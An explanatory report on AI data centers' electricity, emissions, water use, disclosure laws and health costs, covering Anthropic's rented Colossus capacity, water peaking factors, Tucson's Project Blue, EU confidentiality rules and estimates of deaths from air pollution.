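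Asked about the Memphis sites, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company was talking with community members and city officials, including the mayor. Anthropic's written commitments are weaker for rented capacity than for data centers that partners build for it. In *Covering electricity price increases*, Anthropic promises to address the environmental impacts of its own projects. For capacity it leases in existing data centers, it is only "exploring further ways" to address its effect on electricity prices, and that wording doesn't cover air pollution.

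Anthropic pays SpaceX $15 billion a year and has a 90-day exit clause, so it has some power to make meter readings, emissions data or exhaust controls a condition of staying. But SpaceX has the same right to leave, and a developer short of computing capacity may not want to risk losing what it rents.

Anthropic's emissions will be simpler to account for if it owns more of its equipment. It has bought commitments for 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators for $3.4 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited in Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026). If Anthropic runs those generators itself, their carbon dioxide will count as its own direct (Scope 1) emissions.

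### Estimates from satellite images and filings

Without company figures, outsiders have to estimate computing capacity from what they can see. Epoch AI, a research institute, starts with the chillers that remove the servers' heat, because their number and type indicate how much computing a building can support. Its researchers count the chillers in satellite images, use a model to estimate the capacity in megawatts, and compare the result with permits, company statements and what is known about the chips inside. In September 2025 they counted 121 chillers at Colossus 2, enough for about 200 megawatts.

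SpaceX's S-1 offered a rare chance to check this work. The company reported 210 megawatts for the first group of about 110,000 processors at Colossus 2, close to the estimate from the chillers. The clusters and expansion described in the filing add up to about 830 megawatts for the servers. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* calculates that the cooling visible in June 2026 could support about 850 megawatts of computing equipment and the turbines about 900. Yet Epoch's headline figure is 946 megawatts, 11% above its own cooling calculation. For the other site, Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* gives 340 megawatts, while Anthropic has said only that the capacity is more than 300.

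Errors of 10 or 15% therefore seem likely even at two unusually well-documented sites, and they could be larger at sites with no filing to check against. The images can also be temporarily misleading. Epoch's figure for Colossus 1 fell from 340 to 268 megawatts in September 2025, after some chillers disappeared, and returned to 340 in November.

These numbers describe capacity, and electricity use also depends on how hard the machines work. But they allow a rough estimate of the electricity involved in Anthropic's contract. About 220,000 of the 325,000 processors are at Colossus 1 and need about 340 megawatts. If the other 105,000 are like the first group at Colossus 2, they need about 230 megawatts. At full load, all 325,000 would use about 5 million megawatt-hours a year, not counting cooling.

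Better Data Center Project, a group that studies how data centers get their power, estimates that Anthropic's electricity emits an average of about 0.48 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. At that rate, the contract would account for about 2.4 million tons a year if the machines ran at full power, or 1.4 million if they averaged 60%. The higher figure is about a sixth of Google's location-based Scope 2 emissions. Actual emissions could be higher if the turbines supply much of the power, because most portable units are less efficient than a modern gas plant.

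Better Data Center Project has also estimated Anthropic's emissions across all the sites it could identify. Anthropic had contracted for 15 gigawatts of computing by October 2026, and the group could link 5.9 to 9.6 gigawatts of that to specific data centers. The group expects these sites to cause 17 to 38 million tons of carbon dioxide in 2028 (central estimate 32 million). About 87% of the power would come from gas and 11% from coal. The group found that Anthropic had disclosed commitments to renewable power in Norway and Canada but none in the United States.

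The estimate counts marginal emissions, so wind and solar farms already on the grid don't lower Anthropic's figure. The group compares it with the location-based emissions of Google, Microsoft and Meta, which those farms do lower. Even with this mismatch, the central estimate is slightly below the three companies' combined 33 million tons. That total uses Meta's 2024 figure. With Meta's estimated 2025 emissions, it would be about 35 million tons, and only the upper part of the estimate's range is higher than that.

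All of this also assumes the data centers open on schedule. Anthropic could remove much of the uncertainty about its current footprint by publishing metered electricity use for each site.

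## How is data center water use measured, and why is it disputed?

Microsoft took in 13.3 billion liters of water (about 3.5 billion gallons) in the year to June 2025, according to its 2026 fact sheet. It sent 5.1 billion liters back, nearly all of it to city treatment plants. The amount a company takes in is its water withdrawal, and the part it doesn't return, here 8.2 billion liters, is its water consumption.

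Withdrawal matters most to the local utility, which has to treat and deliver every gallon, and consumption matters more to people downstream. Data centers typically consume 70 to 90% of the water they withdraw, because evaporation carries off their heat, while homes consume only 5 to 15%. These figures come from *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, a March 2026 study of data centers and American public water systems by Han, Li and colleagues.

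The industry's usual measure of efficiency is water usage effectiveness:

liters per kilowatt-hour = water consumed on site ÷ electricity used by the computing equipment

A data center with 100 megawatts of computing consumes about 760,000 gallons of water a day if it uses 1.2 liters per kilowatt-hour, which is typical of heavy evaporative cooling, and about 95,000 gallons a day if it uses 0.15 liters per kilowatt-hour.

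This measure leaves out the water that power plants use to generate a data center's electricity, which is usually the larger amount. Most of that water is untreated, so it doesn't take up capacity in a town's drinking-water pipes. But leaving it out makes a data center without evaporative cooling appear to use no water.

### Evaporative, closed-loop and air cooling

Air or liquid carries heat away from a data center's chips, and equipment outside the computer rooms then releases it into the open air. Evaporative systems use water for this second step, while dry coolers blow outdoor air over pipes.

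"Closed loop" normally describes the first stage. The same liquid circulates past the servers for years, so the operator needs little water after the first fill. Oracle's *The facts about Project Jupiter water usage* (2026) gives the first fill at a New Mexico campus as about 2.5 million gallons. But the loop still has to release its heat. Meta's data center in Lebanon, Indiana, will have a closed loop and use no water for most of the year, yet Meta has secured up to 8 million gallons a day. Han and colleagues expect it to need that water for evaporative cooling in the hottest weather.

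Evaporation can cool the loop below the temperature of the outdoor air, which a dry cooler can't do, because water evaporating into dry air gets much colder than the air itself. On a desert afternoon at 40°C and 20% humidity, evaporation can cool water to about 23°C. Air-cooled servers may need a loop at 29°C, which a dry cooler could reach that afternoon only with help from electric chillers. Liquid-cooled AI servers can accept about 40°C, so they can run without evaporation on many more days.

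Amazon says evaporative cooling will cut electricity demand at its Louisiana campuses by 25 to 35% when the grid is under the most strain in summer. The saving over a whole year is smaller. In Nevada, a Google data center that mostly avoids evaporative cooling needs 6 to 10% more electricity for the same computing than one that relies on it. Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* says the company considers water cooling only where local water sources are healthy, and looks to air cooling or recycled water elsewhere. Using recycled wastewater saves drinking water but requires a treatment plant and pipes. SpaceXAI has paused the recycling plant it promised in Memphis.

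### Why the hottest day matters

The title *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* refers to a customer that uses little water over a year but needs a large pipe for a few days. Utilities have to build for the day of highest demand. They compare customers by peaking factor, which is use on the highest day divided by use on an average day. The combined peaking factor of other customers is usually between 1.5 and 2.5. Data centers with cooling towers reach about 2.2, but those that evaporate water only in hot weather often exceed 6 because they use most of their annual water in a few weeks. Newer designs can therefore reduce annual use while raising the peaking factor.

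One data center in Iowa used 4.3 times as much water in its peak month as in an average month. It used enough water in summer to be the local utility's biggest customer for the whole of 2024 and 2025. In 2022, West Des Moines Water Works had announced that it would consider new data centers only if they could greatly reduce their peak use.

To estimate the national need, Han and colleagues took water and energy figures from the 2024 sustainability reports of twelve operators. They worked out an average rate of water use, applied it to forecasts of data center electricity use and calculated

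capacity needed = annual withdrawal ÷ 365 × peaking factor

With a peaking factor of 4.5 and a cost of $10 million to $40 million for each million gallons of daily capacity, they got these results for 2024 to 2030:

| On-site water per kilowatt-hour | New capacity, million gallons a day | Value of that capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at the 2024 level | 697 to 1,451 | $7 billion to $58 billion |
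| Falls 5% a year | 431 to 972 | $4 billion to $39 billion |
| Falls 10% a year | 227 to 604 | $2 billion to $24 billion |

New York City supplies about 1 billion gallons of water on an average day. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but it is between an average and a sum of peaks that would fall on different days in different places. Some of the capacity also already exists.

The peaking factor of 4.5 is the least certain number, and every result in the table scales with it. Northern Virginia's data centers together have a peaking factor of about 3.6, and Han and colleagues added 25% for the reserve that operators request. Without that reserve, the top row would be about 560 to 1,160. The electricity forecasts seem more certain. They range from 415 to 932 terawatt-hours in 2030, and Smith and colleagues' newer central estimate of 649 falls near the middle.

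The argument about peaks doesn't depend on the national total, because each utility has to meet its own peak demand. A data center planned in Wisconsin is expected to use 23,000 gallons of water on an average day, but its request for the hottest day is 700,000. A similar data center could need more than a utility serving between 3,301 and 10,000 people has to spare. Utilities of that size had an average of 680,000 gallons a day to spare in the last federal survey, which dates from 2006.

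| | Data center | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Whole year | 8.4 million gallons | About 84 average households |
| Hottest day | 700,000 gallons | The utility's spare capacity is 680,000 |

The year's total equals only 12 days of use at the peak rate, yet on the hottest day the utility falls 20,000 gallons short, even before it reserves water for firefighting or new homes. Storage tanks can cover a few hours of high demand but not a long heat wave. At the study's prices, 700,000 gallons of new daily capacity would cost between $7 million and $28 million.

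Han and colleagues want operators to publish peak water use for every site, including the highest daily figure for liters per kilowatt-hour. They also want companies to help pay for local water systems and to become "Pipe Neutral" by adding as much capacity as they take. Their score for this is

(capacity added − capacity allocated) ÷ capacity available

In the example, a company that adds nothing scores (0 − 0.70) ÷ 0.68 = −1.03. A score below −1 means the utility can't meet the request. Building 0.70 million gallons of capacity would bring the score to zero. The score is a useful test for pipes and treatment plants, but a larger treatment plant doesn't put more water in a river or aquifer. A water official in Newton County, Georgia, said "we just don't have the water" in response to a developer's request for about 6 million gallons a day.

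The last proposal is to plan water and power together, since a town that refuses to supply water may push a data center toward dry cooling, which would add to summer electricity demand. Han and colleagues estimate that water capacity for 100 megawatts of computing costs $12.5 million to $62.5 million, while the generators needed without it would cost $37 million to $71 million. But they assume that evaporative cooling saves 30 megawatts of generating capacity. The actual reduction in demand is 15 megawatts, which they double because operators tend to reserve twice the power they use. If only 15 megawatts were saved, the generators would cost about $19 million to $35 million, and water would no longer be clearly cheaper.

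### Company figures

The study doesn't name the companies in its data, but the sources and descriptions identify the four largest fairly clearly. These are its estimates for their US data centers in 2024:

| | Liters consumed per kWh of computing | Million gallons consumed | Total electricity ÷ computing electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.13 | 6,110 | 1.09 |
| Microsoft | 0.38 | 780 | 1.16 |
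| Meta | 0.14 | 450 | 1.08 |
| Amazon | 0.10 | 410 | 1.14 |

Google consumed more than three times as much water as the other three combined. Amazon's total is the least reliable because Han and colleagues had to assume how much electricity its data centers used. They also had to convert Amazon's liters per kilowatt-hour from water withdrawn to water consumed. Meta needed as little extra electricity as Google but consumed an eighth as much water per kilowatt-hour. Climate and building design probably explain part of that difference, so the Nevada comparison is better evidence of how much electricity evaporative cooling saves.

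Google's total water consumption rose 34% in 2025 to 10.9 billion gallons, Axios reports. Microsoft's rose 22% in its latest financial year. Microsoft also revised its earlier figures after finding water use it had missed. Its new total for the year to June 2024 is 15% higher than the one Han and colleagues used.

Annual totals don't show how much water Amazon and Meta need from local utilities. Amazon has pledged up to $400 million for public water systems in Louisiana and promised to draw only on "verified surplus water." Meta would need 8 million gallons a day, which is 32% of the new supply planned for its Indiana district, and the full amount may not be available until 2031.

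### What replenishment counts

Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) states that the company's projects replenished about 7.7 billion gallons of water in 2025, or 78% of its freshwater consumption. Google had 165 such projects in 97 watersheds, the areas that drain into a particular river or lake. Google defines replenishment as investing in projects that return water or improve water quality and ecosystem health, so the total is an estimate of what those projects achieve, not a measure of water returned by the data centers themselves.

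The percentage of water a company replenishes also depends on whether it is calculated from freshwater consumption, total consumption, or withdrawals. Google's 78% implies freshwater consumption of about 9.9 billion gallons. Measured against its total consumption of 10.9 billion gallons, the share would be 71%. Microsoft uses a stricter measure, withdrawals. Its *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026) puts replenishment at more than 14 billion liters, slightly above its withdrawals and about 170% of its consumption. If Google consumes three-quarters of the water it withdraws, it replenished only a little over half of its withdrawals.

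Both companies add up water use and replenishment across many places. Suppose a company consumes 100 million gallons in Arizona and 100 million in Oregon, then replenishes 250 million in Oregon. It can report 125% replenishment even though it has returned nothing to the Arizona aquifer. A restored wetland may also hold more water over a year without helping a treatment plant deliver more on a July afternoon.

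Microsoft concedes that replenishing global volumes of water "is not enough." It withdraws half of its water from areas under high water stress, and its sustainability chief, Melanie Nakagawa, says the larger aim is to replenish the same watersheds the company draws from, according to Axios' *Microsoft's AI boom collides with its climate goals* (2026). Google takes 13% of its fresh water from sources at more than medium risk of depletion or scarcity. Healthcare Digital's *Is Google Leading Water Stewardship in Digital Healthcare?* quotes Google's 2030 goal of replenishing more water than it consumes "on average" across its offices and data centers. Google could meet that goal and still leave a shortfall in any one place.

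Google expects its current projects to replenish more than 19 billion gallons of water a year by 2030. That would cover its freshwater consumption only if consumption grows by less than about 14% a year. At 2025's growth rate, consumption would pass 19 billion gallons in 2028.

### Farming, golf and local scarcity

Defenders of data centers point out that the facilities use very little of the country's water. Han and colleagues expect data centers to account for 0.6 to 1.1% of withdrawals by public water systems in 2030 if their efficiency doesn't improve. Public systems take only about 14.5% of the national total, so data centers would account for less than 0.2% of national withdrawals. Crop irrigation accounts for about 43%. A golf course can use half a million gallons on a peak day, which is comparable to some data centers.

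Comparing data centers with farms and golf courses is a good answer to the claim that AI is using up the country's water, but it doesn't help a town whose treatment plant is full. Data centers rely mainly on treated drinking water, whereas farms mostly use untreated water and golf courses get less than a tenth of theirs from municipal supplies. The comparison is fair where farms, golf courses and a city all pump from the same aquifer. There, a modest cut in irrigation could save more water than refusing a data center.

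### Project Blue in Tucson

The dispute over Project Blue, a 290-acre data center campus that Beale Infrastructure planned for Tucson, in the Arizona desert, shows how the choice of comparison affects how large a project's water use looks. Its two data centers would have used 1,910 acre-feet of water a year, or about 620 million gallons. The Arizona Daily Star reported that this was enough for about 7,500 homes and would have made the project the city's biggest water user. It was also less than 2% of the 108,000 acre-feet of demand given in the City of Tucson's *Project Blue Community Meeting* (2025). The city compared the water use of the first phase alone to that of one golf course.

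Beale planned to use drinking water for less than two years, then switch to recycled wastewater delivered through an 18-mile pipeline that it would pay for. It promised to be "water positive" by helping other users conserve, or by buying more supplies or water rights. In August 2025, the city council voted unanimously against annexing the site, which also denied the project city water.

Beale kept the site, which Pima County had agreed to sell, and switched to a closed loop with air cooling. It didn't ask for more electricity, so more of the power would go to cooling and less to computing, the Arizona Daily Star reported. Amazon Web Services, the expected tenant, withdrew after the change, according to Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025). State regulators approved the power agreement that December. When the city found in April 2026 that a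 contractor had used two acre-feet of city water for construction, it revoked the meter and asked Beale to replace the water, according to Tucson Spotlight's *Tucson pulls water access from Project Blue data center*.

The project is now under construction, and Beale says the first phase could be finished by the end of 2028 (Kunichoff, 2026, *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply*). Two wells on the site will supply its water. Beale expects to use 17 to 22 acre-feet a year, about 99% less than it first planned, plus one to three million gallons to fill the cooling loop. The council's refusal therefore saved a great deal of water without stopping the data center, though the project will now use groundwater instead of recycled wastewater. The well permits allow 96.5 acre-feet a year, the Arizona Daily Star reported, at least four times what Beale expects to need.

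## What does the law require companies to disclose?

Microsoft voluntarily lists the electricity use of 29 data center locations. European law requires operators to report much more about each site, but the authorities keep most of it confidential. US disclosure laws deal mainly with company-wide emissions, and few apply specifically to data centers.

| Law | Who reports | What | Who sees it | Penalty |
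|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data center rules | Operators of sites with at least 500 kW of computing | Energy, water, waste heat and renewable power, by site | Governments; the public gets national totals | Set by each country |
| EU corporate sustainability reporting | Companies with over 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover | Climate, pollution and water, where important to the business | Everyone | Set by each country |
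| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models | The model's known or estimated energy use | Regulators, on request | Up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 253 | Companies with over $1 billion in revenue that do business in the state | Scope 1, 2 and, from 2027, Scope 3 emissions | Everyone | Up to $500,000 a year |
| California SB 261 | The same, over $500 million | Financial risks from climate change | Everyone | Up to $50,000 a year |

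### Europe's data center database

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* requires data center operators to report their figures for the previous year to a European database by May 15. They must measure the energy from backup generators separately. The figures cover energy, temperature settings, waste heat, water and renewable power, but not NOx or PM2.5.

Where tenants install their own servers, the landlord files the report and may collect the tenants' figures anonymously. So even the Commission can't always tell how much electricity a particular AI developer used.

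The European Commission (2025) has called the lack of actual consumption data a fundamental problem in regulating data centers, and the database has not yet solved it. Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, report that only 36% of eligible data centers, about 770, had filed reports. The Commission considered 80% of the data reliable. If the errors are spread evenly, the Commission has reliable figures for about 29% of the data centers that should report.

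In the first round of reporting, some countries sent nothing, and some operators reported that their computing equipment used more electricity than the whole building, according to Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data*. No country supplied complete information, as Ireland's climate department pointed out in reply to an EU report criticizing the Irish system (Irish Examiner, *Report criticises Ireland's 'struggle to implement necessary systems'*). The Uptime Institute, which advises and certifies data centers, says many operators withheld some or all of their figures as business secrets.

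### How the site data became confidential

In its first draft, in December 2023, the Commission said only that it would publish the data in aggregated form. A resident might still have been able to request the figures for one site under freedom of information law. Early in 2024, Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, proposed the same new article to prevent such requests. Schmidt and Joyner found the article almost word for word in the final regulation, which declares all information about individual data centers confidential and commercially sensitive.

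The Commission denies copying the industry's text verbatim, according to The Star's *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact* (2026). A spokeswoman acknowledged using parts of the proposals but said the Commission had always intended to protect business secrets. Microsoft and DigitalEurope also asked for changes that they didn't get.

The clause may still be unlawful. The Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information, lets governments protect commercial secrets, but they have to weigh the harm from disclosure against the public interest. In 2010 the EU's highest court held that authorities must do this in each case. The committee that oversees the convention later found that Slovakia had broken the treaty by declaring whole categories of nuclear information secret. *The EU Data Centre Regulation*, by Landmark Chambers, a group of British barristers,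 concludes that a blanket rule for data centers appears inconsistent with both decisions. Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could violate EU transparency rules.

In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to delete the clause (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*).

National governments can also make the figures public, because the directive behind the regulation requires them to have operators publish information about their sites, except for protected secrets. The Netherlands passed a law requiring publication and posted all the 2024 reporting forms, according to the Uptime Institute (2026). Operators fear that other countries will do the same.

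### What the new labels will show

On September 21, 2026, the European Commission issued a rating scheme that will give each data center a public label. The European Parliament and the member states then had two months to object, and the Commission expects the first labels in 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026).

The label resembles the ones on refrigerators. According to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), which describes the July draft, it grades energy and water efficiency from A to G:

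| | Calculation | Class A | Class G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Total energy ÷ energy used by computing equipment | 1.15 or less | More than 1.90 |
| Water | Liters taken in ÷ kilowatt-hours used by computing equipment | 0.10 or less | More than 1.00 |

On these scales, Google's average US data center in 2024 would get an A for energy and a G for water. Both grades measure efficiency, but neighbors care more about the total amount used. A site whose computing equipment draws 300 megawatts all year uses about 2.6 billion kilowatt-hours, so it could take in 260 million liters of water and still get an A. A 1-megawatt site that uses 1.5 liters per kilowatt-hour would get a G, though it takes in only 13 million liters. The grades also cover a whole year, so they can't show whether a site strains the local water supply on the hottest day.

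The energy grade also doesn't penalize an operator for leaving thousands of servers idle, because it compares the building's total energy use with what the computers use. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), the March draft of the scheme, leaves indicators for the computing equipment to a later review. It also leaves open whether to audit the reported data, which is worrying because the first round included impossible figures.

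The label will also show how the data center gets its clean power. The July draft has two measures based on guarantees of origin, Europe's version of renewable energy certificates. The easier measure counts certificates from any connected electricity market, even if they don't match the hour of use. The stricter one requires new power sources and takes account of timing. Since the label shows both, a buyer could see whether a company's clean-power claim depends on the easier measure.

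The industry's main objection is that one scale can't suit every site. Peters (2026) makes this complaint for CCIA, a technology trade association, in *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities*. DIGITALEUROPE's *Position paper on rating and reporting scheme for data centres* (2026) points out that energy, water and heat reuse affect one another, and calls mandatory performance standards premature. The objection to a single scale has some merit, since a data center in Seville that avoids evaporative cooling will usually need more electricity than one in Helsinki, however well its operator runs it. To account for such differences, the March draft proposes publishing a document with each label that puts the figures in context, including the local climate.

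The European Commission is considering minimum standards for data centers. Its consultation closes on December 14, 2026, and it plans to propose a law in the second quarter of 2027, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026).

### Corporate reports and the AI Act

The EU has narrowed its broader sustainability reporting law. The original version would eventually have covered most companies with more than 250 employees. Under changes agreed in December 2025, the law covers only companies that exceed both thresholds in the table, and for most of them the first reports under the new rules will cover 2027. Counting employees is a poor way to find large data centers, because a company can run hundreds of megawatts of computing with far fewer than 1,000 people. Companies still covered may have to report pollutants such as NOx, but people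 can't use a company-wide total to work out how much they are breathing.

The AI Act is the only one of these laws written for AI developers. It requires them to document how much energy a general-purpose model uses, or to estimate this from the computing involved if they don't know. The wording is unclear about whether this covers the energy used to answer users' requests or only the energy used in training. Openly licensed models are exempt unless they pose a systemic risk, and developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Developers must give the figure to the EU's AI Office when asked, but nobody has to publish it.

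### US disclosure laws

California's SB 253 should produce the first legally required emissions figures from several AI companies. The state postponed the first deadline from August 10 to November 10, 2026. The law still lets a company with ten data centers report one total for all of them.

The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued over SB 253 and SB 261, arguing that the laws violated the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak on a controversial subject. In November 2025 a federal appeals court blocked SB 261 while it considered the case, but let SB 253 go ahead.

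Other state laws are narrower. A 2025 Texas law, SB 6, requires new customers that want at least 75 megawatts from the grid to tell the utility about their backup generators. They must also disclose whether they have asked for similar power elsewhere in the state, since developers often apply in several places for one project. This information helps the grid operator plan, but it isn't meant for the public.

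Governors have vetoed some bills that would have given residents more information. In October 2025, California's Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 93, which would have required data centers to report their expected water use, and later their actual use, to their water suppliers. Newsom was reluctant to impose strict reporting rules without knowing how they would affect businesses and their customers. In Virginia, Glenn Youngkin vetoed HB 1601, which would have required developers to study the noise at nearby homes and schools before a large data center could get approval.

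The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, began pilot surveys of data centers in Texas, Washington State and Northern Virginia in 2026. It has reason to be careful, because in 2024 it ordered cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use, then withdrew the survey after the industry sued.

Congress is considering several data center bills, but the main ones on health and the environment would commission studies rather than require companies to report. EESI, a nonprofit that briefs Congress on energy and the environment, describes three. H.R. 7858 would have the Department of Energy study data centers' effects on low-income communities and communities of color, including pollution from backup diesel generators. H.R. 9183, which has a companion bill in the Senate, would assign a broader study to the Environmental Protection Agency and other agencies.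 H.R. 9629 would ask the National Academies for an assessment. These studies could be valuable, but without new reporting requirements, the researchers would have the same shortage of data as everyone else.

### One data center in Virginia, California and Ireland

Suppose a company runs a 300-megawatt data center with diesel backup generators and water from the local utility. A neighbor could expect to find out roughly this much:

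| | Virginia | California | Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Usually only what the company volunteers | Usually only what the company volunteers | Site total confidential; efficiency grade from 2027 |
| Water | Utility records, if released | Forecast in the state's review; utility records, if released | Site total confidential; efficiency grade from 2027 |
| NOx | Limit in the air permit | Limit in the air permit; modeled effect on nearby air | Limit in the license; operator's annual report |
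| Backup generators | Number, size and permitted use | Number, size and permitted use | Number, size and permitted use |

California's review would make the most detail public before construction. The state's Energy Commission reviews power plants of 50 megawatts or more and counts a data center's backup generators together, so a site this large would normally need its approval. The public file would include air modeling and expected water use. In Ireland, the Environmental Protection Agency licenses large groups of generators and publishes the licenses and annual reports.

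The neighbor can learn more about the generators than about anything else, because all three places make the permits public. But a permit shows only how much a site is allowed to emit. Actual emissions may be far lower or, in a long power cut, unusually high. EESI notes that US data centers have no federally enforceable limit on how long they can run generators during emergencies, as long as the operator records the hours.

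If all the generators ran at a combined 300 megawatts for ten hours in a year, they would produce 3,000 megawatt-hours. At 15 kilograms of NOx per megawatt-hour, the rate for diesel without exhaust controls, they would emit about 45 tons. The Irish operator has to send this generator output to the European database, where the neighbor can't see it, while a neighbor in the Netherlands could look for it in the published forms.

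### The case for keeping site data secret

Microsoft gave the Commission its reasons in comments quoted by Landmark Chambers. It said competitors could use a site's electricity and data traffic figures to find the busiest markets and decide where to invest, and attackers could use bandwidth figures to work out how much traffic would overwhelm a data center. It also said some sites hold government data at secret locations.

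The security argument for confidentiality is strongest for data traffic indicators, which the March 2026 draft drops. The draft also exempts sites that serve only defense and civil protection. Neither concern justifies withholding how much water an ordinary data center used last year.

The commercial argument is stronger, particularly when a building has one tenant, because competitors could use the electricity figure to estimate how much computing the tenant runs. But they can already make a rough estimate from satellite images, as Epoch AI does. Microsoft's own list of 29 locations also suggests that annual electricity figures aren't always too sensitive to publish. Publishing them a year late would protect most of the information that is still sensitive. Microsoft told Schmidt and Joyner that it supports greater transparency, provided it can protect confidential business information.

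Companies may also object to reporting the same data several times. The complaint is fair, but a shared database solves the problem whether or not its entries are public. The March draft would generate labels automatically from existing reports and let the EU's statistics office use the same data.

Sources close to the Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that the Commission worries operators would stop reporting if their figures became public. But nearly two-thirds of eligible sites weren't reporting even with confidentiality guaranteed, so stronger enforcement would probably do more than confidentiality to increase reporting. The Uptime Institute raises a better objection, that public labels would draw scrutiny to operators who report everything but not to those who withhold data. Publishing the names of sites that fail to report would reduce the advantage of withholding data.

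The US Energy Information Administration sets a useful precedent by publishing fuel use and electricity production for individual power plants, including many owned by competing companies. It would be odd to publish a gas plant's annual output but withhold the consumption of the data center it was built to serve.

The evidence that disclosure changes behavior comes mostly from other industries. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) found that larger water utilities in Massachusetts cut their violations of drinking water rules by 30 to 44% after a federal law made them mail customers a yearly report on water quality. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) found that US industrial facilities cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8% after the government began publishing figures for each one, apparently because managers could compare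 their plants with others. Data centers may respond less, since a town can't easily switch to a cleaner one. In both studies, the published figures also identified individual utilities or facilities, unlike Europe's national totals.

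## How large is the health cost of data center electricity nationwide?

The power plants that supplied US data centers in 2023 caused roughly 400 to 650 early deaths, according to two studies that used different models. If data centers grow quickly, annual deaths could pass 1,000 by 2028. Companies don't publish the PM2.5 and NOx emissions behind these deaths, so researchers start from electricity use and power plant records, then model where the pollution goes and how many people it harms.

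Han, Wu and colleagues (2024) published the best-known estimate in *The Unpaid Toll*, which they revised in 2026 and retitled *Health-Informed Computing*. This paper is separate from the water study *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*.

### From electricity use to deaths

Han and colleagues divide the country into 14 grid regions. In each region, they assign data centers a share of the power plants' pollution equal to their share of electricity demand. Suppose a region's plants emit 20,000 tons of sulfur dioxide, a gas from burning coal that forms PM2.5 in the air. If data centers use 5% of the region's electricity, their share is 1,000 tons. Clean-power contracts don't reduce this share, just as they don't reduce location-based carbon emissions. The researchers then add the exhaust from diesel backup generators, which they assume emit 10% of what their permits allow.

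The next step uses COBRA, an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) model that turns changes in emissions into estimated illness, deaths and costs for each county. EPA's *User's Manual for the Co-Benefits Risk Assessment Health Impacts Screening and Mapping* (2024) describes it as a screening tool for quick comparisons before a more detailed study. COBRA contains a table of how much one county's pollution raises PM2.5 and ozone in others. The table simplifies results from a more complex model, so a run takes only 5 to 15 minutes.

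For PM2.5, the number of deaths in a county comes from this formula:

deaths = baseline deaths × (1 − exp(−β × change in PM2.5))

Baseline deaths are the deaths expected in a year from all causes. β measures how steeply the death rate rises with PM2.5, and it comes from studies of large groups of people who breathe different amounts of it. COBRA uses two values from different studies, 0.00639 and 0.01133. An extra microgram of PM2.5 per cubic meter of air raises the death rate by about 0.6% with the lower value and about 1.1% with the higher one.

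*Air quality and health impacts of Data Center electricity demand* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that data center electricity added 0.02 to 0.08 micrograms in 2023. If it adds 0.05 micrograms in a county with 10,000 deaths a year, the lower β gives 10,000 × (1 − exp(−0.00032)), or about 3 deaths, and the higher gives about 6. No doctor could identify the people who died as a result, because the estimate adds up a tiny increase in risk for everyone in the county.

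The national total is the sum of many such small numbers, so it depends on whether a little extra PM2.5 does harm in fairly clean air. The federal limit is an annual average of 9 micrograms per cubic meter, and Han and colleagues cite an EPA projection that only 53 counties will exceed it in 2032. If air below the limit were harmless, most of the estimated deaths would drop out of the total.

The evidence suggests that pollution below the legal limit is still harmful. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* points out that the limit is a policy choice and that expert reviews have found no safe threshold. The relationship between exposure and deaths is less certain below about 8 micrograms per cubic meter, but some studies find that deaths rise faster with exposure at those levels than at higher ones.

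### Putting a price on a death

COBRA values each death at $14.0 million in 2023 and $15.1 million in 2028, in 2023 dollars. Economists call this the value of a statistical life. They derive it from what people will pay to reduce small risks, using surveys and the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay. If 100,000 people would each pay $140 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would pay $14 million in total to prevent one expected death. The three to six deaths in the example county would cost about $45 million to $79 million.

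At these prices, deaths account for about nine-tenths of the health cost that Han and colleagues report. Most of the rest comes from illness and missed work or school. A health cost of $20 billion is therefore mostly the value people place on not dying early, rather than money that hospitals or insurers pay.

In January 2026, the EPA announced that it would stop putting dollar values on the health benefits of reducing PM2.5 and ozone in its air pollution rules, according to Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). The change came with a rule on combustion turbines, which some data centers run on site. The EPA said its earlier figures gave the public a false sense of precision.

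Resources for the Future replies that the agency had published ranges and confidence intervals for decades, and still gives industry's costs in dollars in its analysis of the turbine rule. The reply is persuasive. Uncertainty is a good reason to publish a wide range, but leaving the benefits out of the total has the same effect as valuing them at zero.

### The estimates for 2023 and 2028

Han and colleagues give one estimate for 2023 and two for 2028:

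| | 2023 | 2028, low growth | 2028, high growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center electricity, terawatt-hours | 176 | 325 | 580 |
| Deaths from grid power | 401 | 650 | 1,165 |
| Deaths from backup generators | 32 | 54 | 97 |
| Total health cost | $6.7 billion | $11.7 billion | $20.9 billion |
| Average cost per household | $47 | $79 | $142 |
| Share of the health cost of all US stationary fuel burning | 1.3% | 2.0% | 3.5% |

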